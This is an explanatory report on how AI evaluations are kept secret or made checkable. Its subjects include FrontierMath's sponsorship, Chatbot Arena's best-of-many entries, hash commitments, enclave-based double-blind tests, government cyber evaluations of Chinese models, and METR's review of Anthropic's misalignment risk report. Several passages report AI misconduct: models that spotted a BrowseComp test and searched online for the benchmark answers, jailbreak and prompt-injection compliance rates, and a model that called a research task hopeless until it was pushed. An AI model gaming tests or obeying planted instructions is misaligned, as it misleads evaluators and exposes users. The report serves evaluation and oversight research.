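The secrecy also encouraged suspicion of the NSA. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) suspects that the agency has known of the weakness since at least 2015, citing its removal of P-256 from its recommended list that year. The NSA could have dropped P-256 for an innocent reason, such as wanting a wider safety margin for all classified data. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but he had heard about it from the NSA, so his statement will not persuade anyone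 who distrusts the agency.

### Should the companies have published?

The companies had a much stronger reason for secrecy than with HAWK, which nobody was using. If the weakness is in 256-bit curves, it affects a large share of the world's web connections and messaging apps, and replacing the curves will take years. Publishing the method now would help attackers more than defenders, who already know what to switch to. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. They also point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research, so the secret may not last.

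From the announcement alone, rival laboratories now know that some widely used scheme has a flaw that an AI model can find. That knowledge may help them find it too. When Anthropic's researcher first asked Mythos Preview to improve on the known attacks on AES, it responded that the task was hopeless, and it made progress only after he told it to stop assuming so.

On the other side, people have to make expensive decisions without knowing what the flaw is. Valsorda suggests RSA or P-384 as a stopgap for systems that cannot change quickly, but that effort would be wasted if the flaw affects those algorithms too. Foreign governments have a further worry because the NSA knows about the flaw and can read more foreign communications the longer other countries take to switch. The Rupture Brief complains that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of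 two companies and the officials they consult.

| | HAWK, July 2026 | Undisclosed findings, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In use | No | Yes |
| Algorithm named | Yes | No |
| Method published | Yes, with working code | No |
| Who could check it | Anyone | People with access from the companies or governments |
| Time between discovery and announcement | At least a month | Withheld |
| Remedy | Withdraw the scheme | Replace public-key cryptography across the internet |

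Withholding the method was probably right, but the companies could have offered more evidence. If the attack is fast enough, an outside group could create a public key from a lottery draw, so that nobody knows the matching secret number, and ask the companies to find that number. Anyone could check the answer in a fraction of a second without learning how the companies found it. The test would reveal which kind of scheme is weak, but many experts have already guessed. The companies could demonstrate a slow attack on a smaller key, though that would be less convincing.

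CIRG had made a more modest request two days before the US warning. It asked AI companies to tell cryptographers which systems they had attacked, which attacks had failed and how much effort they had spent on each system. A list of failed attacks gives away less than a successful method, and it would help people choose replacements. Outsiders know, for instance, that the companies found no practical attack on ML-KEM, but they don't know how hard the companies tried.

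Independent researchers may also find it harder to check for themselves, because both companies are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. Such safeguards had already kept two models out of CryptanalysisBench.

When AI testers find that a model can help someone build a weapon, they face a similar choice about who, apart from the company and its own government, should be allowed to check the evidence.

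## AI benchmarks with sponsors and secret questions

Publishing an AI benchmark's questions may let models learn the answers before they take the test, but keeping the questions secret prevents outsiders from checking whether the test is any good or who has seen it in advance.

Three well-known benchmarks have handled this problem differently. FrontierMath tests mathematical ability, Chatbot Arena records which answers people prefer, and AILuminate tests safety. The first two led to public disputes, and a safety test could run into the same problems. A sponsor could get early access to the questions, or a company could enter 27 versions of its model and publicise the best score.

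### How models learn the test

When test questions or answers end up in a model's training data, researchers call it contamination. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest site but none of ten recent ones, probably because it had memorised the old ones. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test data for about half of 31 models.

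Hidden questions can leak too. To test a closed model, an evaluator normally sends it the questions over the internet, so the company's servers receive all of them. The company may promise not to keep a copy, but outsiders can't check.

Some models can also look for the answers during the test. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes models that, while taking a web research test called BrowseComp, recognised they were being tested and searched online for the benchmark itself.

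One partial defence is a canary, a unique random string that the benchmark's makers put in their files. A model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on those files. Canaries mostly detect accidental training, since a company that meant to cheat could delete the string before training. Another defence is to keep replacing the questions, though that makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's.

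### FrontierMath's undisclosed sponsor

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. It had paid mathematicians to write several hundred very hard problems and made them sign confidentiality agreements. According to Fortune (2025), models such as GPT-4 scored less than 2%. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

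In January 2025, a contractor who had worked on the benchmark complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many contributors had not known about the funding. Epoch then explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had the questions and solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch would hold back.

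Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. Epoch asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before the o3 launch. The contract didn't stop Epoch from telling contributors that some AI company was paying, however. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and wrote that openness with contributors should have been a non-negotiable part of the deal.

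Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had made a "verbal agreement" not to train on the problems. Commenters on the forum replied that a company can benefit from a test without training on it, by trying many experimental models on the problems and keeping whichever changes raise the score. Some also thought that contributors had hoped to warn the world of dangerous abilities, but had instead given a developer a target.

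Nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the 25% was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that o3 scored lower when Epoch ran that test in April 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests several innocent reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing time, and it ran an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch ran 290. Outsiders couldn't tell which reason was right because they couldn't run either test.

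### What the held-out problems showed

Held-out problems are a check on the sponsor. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see, its models should do better on those than on the held-out ones.

The economist Paul Romer thought Epoch's version of this safeguard was a sham. He pointed out in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would still receive the 50 questions and could pay mathematicians to solve them. He was right that the safeguard was weak. Epoch later added a harder set, Tier 4, and kept 20 of its problems from OpenAI entirely.

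The table combines results from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, which tested GPT-5.2 Pro, and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Problems | What OpenAI has | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 237 in Tiers 1–3 | Questions and solutions | – | 52% |
| 53 in Tiers 1–3 | Questions only | – | 42% |
| 28 in Tier 4 | Questions and solutions | 18% | 25% |
| 20 in Tier 4 | Neither | 50% | 55% |

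On Tier 4, both models did better on the held-out problems, which OpenAI had never seen. Cheating would produce the opposite result, though the held-out problems may just be easier. On Tiers 1–3, scores were lower on the held-out problems, but 53 problems are too few to reveal anything but blatant cheating. The margin of error on that 10-point gap is about 15 points either way, so the results are consistent with both an honest score and one inflated by 25 points. Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps statistically significant.

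The secret problems also contained many mistakes, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted each problem. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Outsiders would probably have found many of the errors sooner if they could have read the problems.

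### What Epoch changed

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they start work. It has also become more open about payments. When xAI paid for a test of its model Grok 4, Epoch disclosed the payment beside the results and said it publishes all results regardless of performance.

Epoch AI's next benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, has no secret answers. It consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Epoch can publish the questions because nobody knows the answers, and a computer program checks any solution that a model proposes. One problem is to find a polynomial with a certain rare property, which is easy to check for but very hard to achieve.

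Epoch AI alone owns this benchmark. It sells access to the checking programs and has pledged to offer everyone the same terms. Epoch discloses in *About FrontierMath* that OpenAI was still the only buyer at the full launch in July 2026.

This approach would be hard to copy for most safety tests. A program can check a polynomial, but deciding whether an answer would help a poisoner usually takes an expert or another AI model, and either can be wrong.

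### Twenty-seven entries on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type in a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, much as chess federations rate players. Visitors keep supplying new prompts, so there is no fixed set of questions to leak. The score reflects which answers voters like, and those need not be safe or even correct.

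*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model at once without having to publish all the results. Meta tested 27 in March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10, and Cohere, a smaller AI company whose researchers helped write the study, tested 4.

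Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are all equally good. Suppose Meta's 27 versions all have a true score of 1,300, but each gets a limited number of votes, so its measured score has a standard error of 10 points. About two-thirds of the measured scores will then fall within 10 points of 1,300, and the highest will on average be two standard errors too high, at 1,320.

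| Versions tested | Average inflation of the best score | Best score if all deserve 1,300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1,300 |
| 4 | 1.0 standard errors | 1,310 |
| 10 | 1.5 standard errors | 1,315 |
| 27 | 2.0 standard errors | 1,320 |
| 100 | 2.5 standard errors | 1,325 |

A rival that entered one equally good model would expect to finish 20 points behind. The gap is small, since a model with a true 20-point lead would win about 53% of votes, but it could easily determine who comes first.

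Operators can remove this kind of inflation by discarding the early votes and scoring the winner on new ones. But if a company's 27 entries differ, it can still find out which style voters like best, an advantage over a company with one entry. The version it chooses will then really be better at winning votes, perhaps because it flatters people or writes longer answers.

The leaderboard's operators disputed the study, replying that any company may submit as many versions as it likes, so one that submits fewer is not being treated unfairly. That is a reasonable answer to a competitor, but it doesn't help someone who sees only the winning score. Readers need to know how many versions a company tried, just as they need to know how many seeds were tried for the NIST curves.

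The same arithmetic applies to safety scores. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model that each give a harmful answer to 2% of prompts, and tests each version on its own random sample of 1,000. The lowest measured rate will typically be about 1.2%. The developer could truthfully publish that figure, and the model would look much safer than it is.

### AILuminate's hidden prompts

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs AILuminate, which tests whether a model gives harmful answers. Its prompts cover subjects such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. MLCommons releases some prompts for practice and hides others for official tests. It also keeps a reserve of prompts that no model has processed.

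Trask and colleagues describe how MLCommons divides the work. Its working groups define the hazards and decide what counts as a violation. Those rules had reached version 1.4 by late 2026. Separate suppliers write the prompts under confidentiality agreements, and MLCommons does not share the prompts broadly with the working groups. A company with an employee in a working group can therefore influence the rules but should not learn the prompts.

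This arrangement is better than FrontierMath's, where a single company paid for the questions, owned them and took the test. But it offers less protection against rules that are too easy for everyone, because the companies in a consortium all benefit from a low pass mark, even though they compete with one another. Outsiders can check for this only if they can read the rules.

### Public design, private questions

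Truong and colleagues think benchmark makers should publish a test's design, meaning what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They think the makers should hide its content, meaning the questions, answers and scoring method.

Their model is the SAT, the American university entrance exam. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades, so critics can debate whether the exam is fair without seeing next month's questions. Similarly, NIST publishes the protocols and results of its face recognition software tests but not the test images.

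Truong and colleagues also borrow an argument from economics for keeping a benchmark's scoring weights uncertain. A company that knows exactly how a benchmark weights its parts will work on whichever part earns the most points. If the tester announces two possible sets of weights and picks one at random, a cautious company has to prepare for both.

I think their recommendation hides too much. It keeps the scoring thresholds secret along with the questions, so people may suspect that the tester moved a threshold to help somebody. Publishing the rule for what counts as a dangerous answer will sometimes help companies prepare for the test, but it reveals far less than publishing the questions, and it lets outsiders check whether the rule makes sense. If the tester wants the weights to be uncertain, it can publish both sets and choose between them by a public random draw.

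### Committing to questions in advance

Even with a public design, a tester could quietly drop questions that a favoured company's model got wrong. A hash commitment makes this detectable. It uses a hash function, such as SHA-3, to fix the questions before the test without revealing them:

1. The tester puts the questions, answers and scoring rule in a file and adds a long secret random number.
2. The tester hashes the file and publishes the fingerprint with the date.
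3. Companies' models take the test.
4. Once the questions are no longer in use, the tester publishes the file, including the random number.
5. Anyone can hash the file and compare the result with the fingerprint from step 2.

Changing a single comma would produce a completely different fingerprint. To cheat, the tester would need to prepare two different files with the same fingerprint, which isn't feasible with a good hash function. The random number stops people from checking guesses about the contents by hashing them.

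A tester can reveal some questions without waiting years if it commits to each one separately, using a different random number for each. It can then open 20 questions chosen by a public lottery and keep the rest secret, so reviewers can judge the quality of a fair sample.

Without that kind of review, a commitment proves that the questions stayed the same but not that they were good. Epoch could have committed to every problem in the first version of FrontierMath, and the fingerprints would have matched even though 42% of the problems needed fixing or removing. The commitment also would not have revealed that OpenAI had a copy.

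A tester could also commit to 27 versions of a benchmark and later open only the one that gave the result it wanted. To prevent this, the tester must announce beforehand which commitment belongs to which test. It can still make honest corrections by publishing a new fingerprint, explaining what changed and reporting the scores under both versions.

### Hashmarks

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) uses hashing for a different purpose, to keep dangerous answers secret. If a benchmark tests whether a model can explain how to make a biological weapon, its answer key can't be published safely, because the key would itself be a guide to making one. A hashmark is a benchmark with readable questions and hashed answers. Anyone can put the questions to a model, hash its answers and count how many match the published hashes.

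Experts write the questions and send them to an auditor along with hashed answers. The auditor passes the questions to the other experts, who answer them and hash their answers in the same way. The auditor keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and the hashes match. This lets the auditor check that the experts agree without reading a dangerous answer.

The method works only for questions with one exact answer, and everyone must follow the same spelling rules because "ethanol" and "Ethanol" have unrelated hashes. It suits the name of a chemical but not an explanation of how to use it.

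Its main weakness is that an attacker can guess answers. If the answer is yes or no, the attacker can hash both and see which one matches. For longer answers, Bricman suggests a deliberately slow hash function that takes about a minute per guess on one processor core. Each answer is also hashed together with its question, so an attacker has to start again for every question.

This gives only limited protection. An attacker would need about a week to try 10,000 chemical names on one core, but only ten minutes on a thousand. A language model can shorten the list. If it gives the right answer once in every hundred tries, the attacker can expect to find it in under two hours on one core. Bricman acknowledges this and aims only to make the attack require enough computation that people look elsewhere. An ordinary hash commitment resists guessing much better because its random number stays secret,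 but that also means nobody can use it to mark answers until the tester reveals the number.

### Secret questions for a secret model

Neither kind of hashing stops the questions from leaking during the test. Evaluators could prevent this by running the model on their own computers, but companies rarely hand over a closed model's weights, the numbers that make it work. In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported a test in which neither side had to reveal its secrets to the other.

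They used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory. Even the owner of the computer can't read what is inside. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a hash of the software it is running. Outsiders can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the software they expect. A double-blind evaluation then goes as follows:

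1. One side rents a server with an enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Both sides check the signed hash to make sure the enclave is running the agreed software.
3. The company uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions, both encrypted.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts of its own code, provided that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list that can't send data out.
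5. If both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever they agreed should have them.

The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller and older models, and the questions came from AILuminate's reserve. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff mark them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work, while legal agreements and code review took far more effort.

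A 2024 trial by the British government's AI institute and Anthropic had used only GPT-2, a public model from 2019, and five rows of data. The new test was the first to protect both one organisation's proprietary model and another's closed benchmark.

The protection has gaps, most of which Trask and colleagues admit:

- **Unread code.** Google's engineers couldn't rewrite all of the model's software using open components in the time they had, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could not inspect.
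- **Software nobody else can rebuild.** Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't reproduce the exact version that ran.
- **Google's many roles.** An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't work together against them. Here the cloud provider also owned the model, and its service checked the enclave's signature. Half of the paper's 30 authors work at Google.

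None of this suggests that Google looked at the prompts. AVERI knew about the unread code and judged the setup good enough for a pilot. But a foreign government that distrusts Google would still have to take the company's word on some points. It would also need other evidence that the prompts were well chosen and that the model in the enclave was the one Google's customers use.

Google could answer part of the third objection by running its model in an enclave on a competitor's cloud and letting someone else check the signature. The unread code is a harder problem, because a company's most valuable secrets may be in the parts it least wants to rewrite.

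## Government tests of AI models, at home and across borders

Government institutes can test AI models that most outside researchers never see. A company may lend them a model before its release, or a version with some of its safeguards switched off. The institutes also publish verdicts on models from other countries, which raises the old worry about whose interests the tester serves.

### Who does the testing

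In the United States, the main tester is NIST's CAISI. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its new name in June 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

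The same page lists two tasks for CAISI that have little to do with measurement: guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". Critics of cryptographic standards worried mostly about the NSA's motives, and NIST could at least claim to be separate from the NSA. CAISI, however, has the job of promoting American AI models as well as measuring foreign ones.

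Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tracked the hacking abilities of leading models since 2023, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* UK AISI and its US counterpart belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in November 2024. The network's *Best Practice* lists the other members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

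### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

A White House plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of the leading Chinese models. Most of these are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own computers.

| Published | Chinese model | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | The best US model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks |
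| December 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind the best US models |
| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Similar to a US model about 6 months older |
| July 2026, with UK AISI | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | Well below the best US models at hacking |
| September 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | The strongest open-weight model at hacking |

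For the first report, CAISI compared the three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Software agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

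NIST's announcement quoted Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST's choice of a Belgian cipher for AES had helped win foreigners' trust. Lutnick's remarks probably reduced that trust, however good the tests were.

One of the tests measured how often a model echoed Chinese Communist Party narratives. On a later version, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. A buyer might well want to know this, but a test for one government's talking points will not detect another's, and a Chinese institute could easily write a similar test for U.S. government talking points.

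The 2026 reports are more restrained and include results that favour the Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than the closest US model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the public hijacking attacks tested worked on GLM-5.2, although the model would help write attack code if nobody mentioned a malicious purpose.

### How CAISI counts the months

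CAISI (2026) turned DeepSeek V4's scores into a figure of eight months with a method from school testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

Under CAISI's method, a model has an even chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty matches its ability. CAISI estimates both ability and difficulty from the results of many models on many tasks, then rescales them so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten.

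DeepSeek V4 scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10<sup>460/400</sup>, or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier.

An average like this depends on which tests it includes. CAISI weighted five subjects equally, and V4's results varied widely between them.

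| Benchmark | Subject | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Yes | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | Yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench | Software | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |

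On public mathematics and science tests, DeepSeek's V4 roughly matched Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. V4 trailed badly on both private tests and on a hacking test that CAISI built. One explanation is that DeepSeek's training had prepared V4 for the well-known tests, through contamination or deliberate practice. Another is that CAISI's own tests happen to suit US models. The mathematics scores are too close to 100% to help decide between these explanations.

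### What a doubter could repeat

An engineer in Beijing who distrusted these results could download V4 and run the public tests, but not PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. The engineer could run the hacking test, but CAISI had given V4 only some of the test's 285 challenges and estimated the full score from those.

Outsiders can check the scores for Chinese models in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report more easily than the scores for US models. To measure the full abilities of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, CAISI used versions with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot get. The safeguards are likely to affect scores most on hacking tasks.

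Critics could object that a rival country's agency chose the tests. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. Publishing a dated hash of the list beforehand would let outsiders verify that. Outsiders can at least see that CAISI reused eight of the nine benchmarks when it tested GLM-5.2 two months later. It replaced the ninth, ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done poorly, with a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench.

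CAISI also tried to test the Chinese models fairly. It used the settings their developers recommended and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. For GLM-5.2, it reproduced two of Z.ai's scores. It also used Z.ai's special prompt for mathematics, without which the scores were 5–10% lower.

The Chinese developers' figures are more favorable. DeepSeek's figures put V4 level with US models released only two months earlier. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8. DeepSeek, like CAISI, chose its own benchmarks, and it had more to gain from a good result than CAISI's staff had from a bad one.

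Other testers also find a gap. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Barry of Epoch AI reached a similar figure for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Neither organization is as independent of CAISI as a Chinese or Indian institute would be, since UK AISI works with CAISI and Epoch has sold work to OpenAI. But both used their own methods, so CAISI's choice of tests would not easily explain all three results.

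### The same test in Japan and the United States

Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench gives a more direct comparison between countries. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model writes attack code for each flaw, and a program runs it and awards up to 16 points based on what the code achieves. Code earns all 16 points if it lets an attacker run any program inside the test system.

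In October 2026 Japan's AI Safety Institute ran the test on GLM-5.3, which scored 0.61 points on average, compared with 2.80 for the older GLM-5.2. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the institute's staff then read the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had submitted no code for marking in 32 of the 41 tasks.

The staff changed three settings that controlled whether the model could see its own earlier reasoning and whether its reasoning mode was on. GLM-5.3 then submitted code in every task, and its score rose to 8.34, nearly fourteen times its earlier score. Because they changed all three settings at once, they could not tell which had made the difference.

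The table converts the published scores to percentages of the maximum.

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, original settings | 17.5% | 32.6% | 3.8% |
| Japan, new settings | 21.0% | Not rerun | 52.1% |
| CAISI | 21.4% | 38.1% | About 61% |
| Z.ai | – | – | About 54% |

The Japanese and American results for GLM-5.2 almost agree. For GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, the American score, from CAISI, is higher than both Japan's and the developer's. The gap with Japan's is at least partly because CAISI gave the model three tries at each task and kept the best, while Japan gave it one. A model that succeeds on 40% of its tries at a task will succeed at least once in three tries about 78% of the time.

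A high score for hacking reflects well on a model's engineers, but it is also an argument for restricting public access to the model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, cite CAISI's assessment alongside their own finding that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never got past Claude's. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai.

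If the Japanese institute had published its first result, defenders would have badly underestimated a hacking tool that anyone can download. Z.ai could reasonably have suspected sabotage if such a low score had come from CAISI. The Japanese staff caught the problem by comparing the result with an older model's and reading detailed logs. Other testers' scores on the same public benchmark could also have exposed it. The drawback of a public benchmark, as the institute acknowledged, is that GLM-5.3's training data may have included published fixes or attack code for these flaws.

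### Testing together

Britain and the United States have also tested models jointly. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published results for Kimi K3 a week after its release. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The GLM-5.2 score was slightly higher than the one CAISI had reported earlier that month.

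The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network that nobody was defending and whose builders had left a way in. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It finished the attack in one of its ten attempts.

A joint report shows that two governments accept the same result. Two separate tests would give outsiders a better check, because outsiders could see whether the governments' institutes reached the same figures independently.

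The international network's guidance, issued in July 2026, deals with the problem the Japanese institute ran into. It recommends that testers mark every model's answers in the same way, but allows them to use different prompts and settings to find out the most each model can do. It also recommends that they record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the score, and that they compare automatic marking with human judgement on a sample of answers.

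The guidance covers only the simpler kinds of testing. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps human users, and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. It also mostly leaves out tests of agents, such as the simulated network. It does not cover how to interpret results, so two members could follow it exactly and still disagree about whether a model was dangerous.

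China, India and Russia do not belong to the network, so a Chinese company that objects to its methods has no member government to argue its case. ISO was more inclusive, and its dispute over Simon and Speck involved both Russia and China.

Talks between the United States and China have not yet filled this gap. After a summit in September 2026, Axios reported that the US had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. In November, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, spoke of keeping AI under human control. These commitments to talk and to keep people in charge do not require either government to accept the other's test results. The incident channel might be useful if one country's testers found something alarming in the other's model.

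### Access before release

The US government also wants to test American models before their public release. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. The White House has kept the framework's text private, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it, so outsiders cannot see which tests the framework calls for or what happens when a model does badly.

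It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October an analysis on the legal site Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. CAISI is part of the department that forced the withdrawal, so a company deciding whether to lend it a model has to consider the risk of government restrictions as well as a bad score.

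NIST states on its CAISI page that the centre will coordinate with the Intelligence Community and several departments, including Defense, to develop evaluation methods and carry out evaluations. The page does not name the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, or give any agency a veto over tests or results.

These agencies are worth involving because they know a lot about how real attackers work. The secrecy around the framework is not evidence that any of them has tampered with a test. SKIPJACK was also secret, and it turned out to be a sound cipher. But when NIST deferred to the NSA over Dual EC, outsiders had no way of knowing, and NIST afterwards began to identify the NSA's contributions to its cryptographic standards. The announcement of the 2025 DeepSeek report mentions private benchmarks that CAISI built with "other federal agencies" but does not name the agencies.

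## Outside reviewers inside AI companies

AI companies also show private reviewers some of the evidence they keep from the public. The best-known is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that misalignment in the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developer did not intend.

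### Anthropic's argument

The claim comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document published in August. In simplified form, the argument has four layers:

1. The models probably lack the skill to do serious harm without anyone noticing.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
3. Severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
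4. If a model did misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage.

The monitoring includes software that reviews records of what models did inside the company, and controls that block some actions. Anthropic admits that its models may have more hidden ability, and recognise tests more often, than it believes. It had also become less confident since its previous report. The company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the document.

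### Why METR agreed but called the evidence inadequate

METR received the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report, which contains examples that the company withheld from the public version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on that document alone and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The withheld examples made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

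METR could have less confidence in the monitoring and still agree with the conclusion, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is badly misaligned, a 10% chance that such a model could do catastrophic harm, and a 20% chance that monitoring would fail to stop it. The overall risk is 0.1%. If monitoring would fail 60% of the time, the risk triples to 0.3%, which is still fairly low. But if the next model is capable enough to raise the 10% to 80%, the risk under that weaker monitoring becomes 2.4%, so a conclusion that depends on what models can't do needs revising whenever they improve.

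METR had reached a similar split verdict in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

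A newspaper could accurately summarise either review as "METR agrees with Anthropic", and its readers would miss most of what METR found.

### Compared with the SKIPJACK panel

The five experts who inspected the NSA's secret SKIPJACK cipher in 1993 were in much the same position as METR. The table compares their inspection with METR's October review and with a longer METR study, published in November, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

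| | SKIPJACK panel, 1993 | METR's review, October 2026 | METR's study, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who let the reviewers in | NIST | Anthropic | Anthropic |
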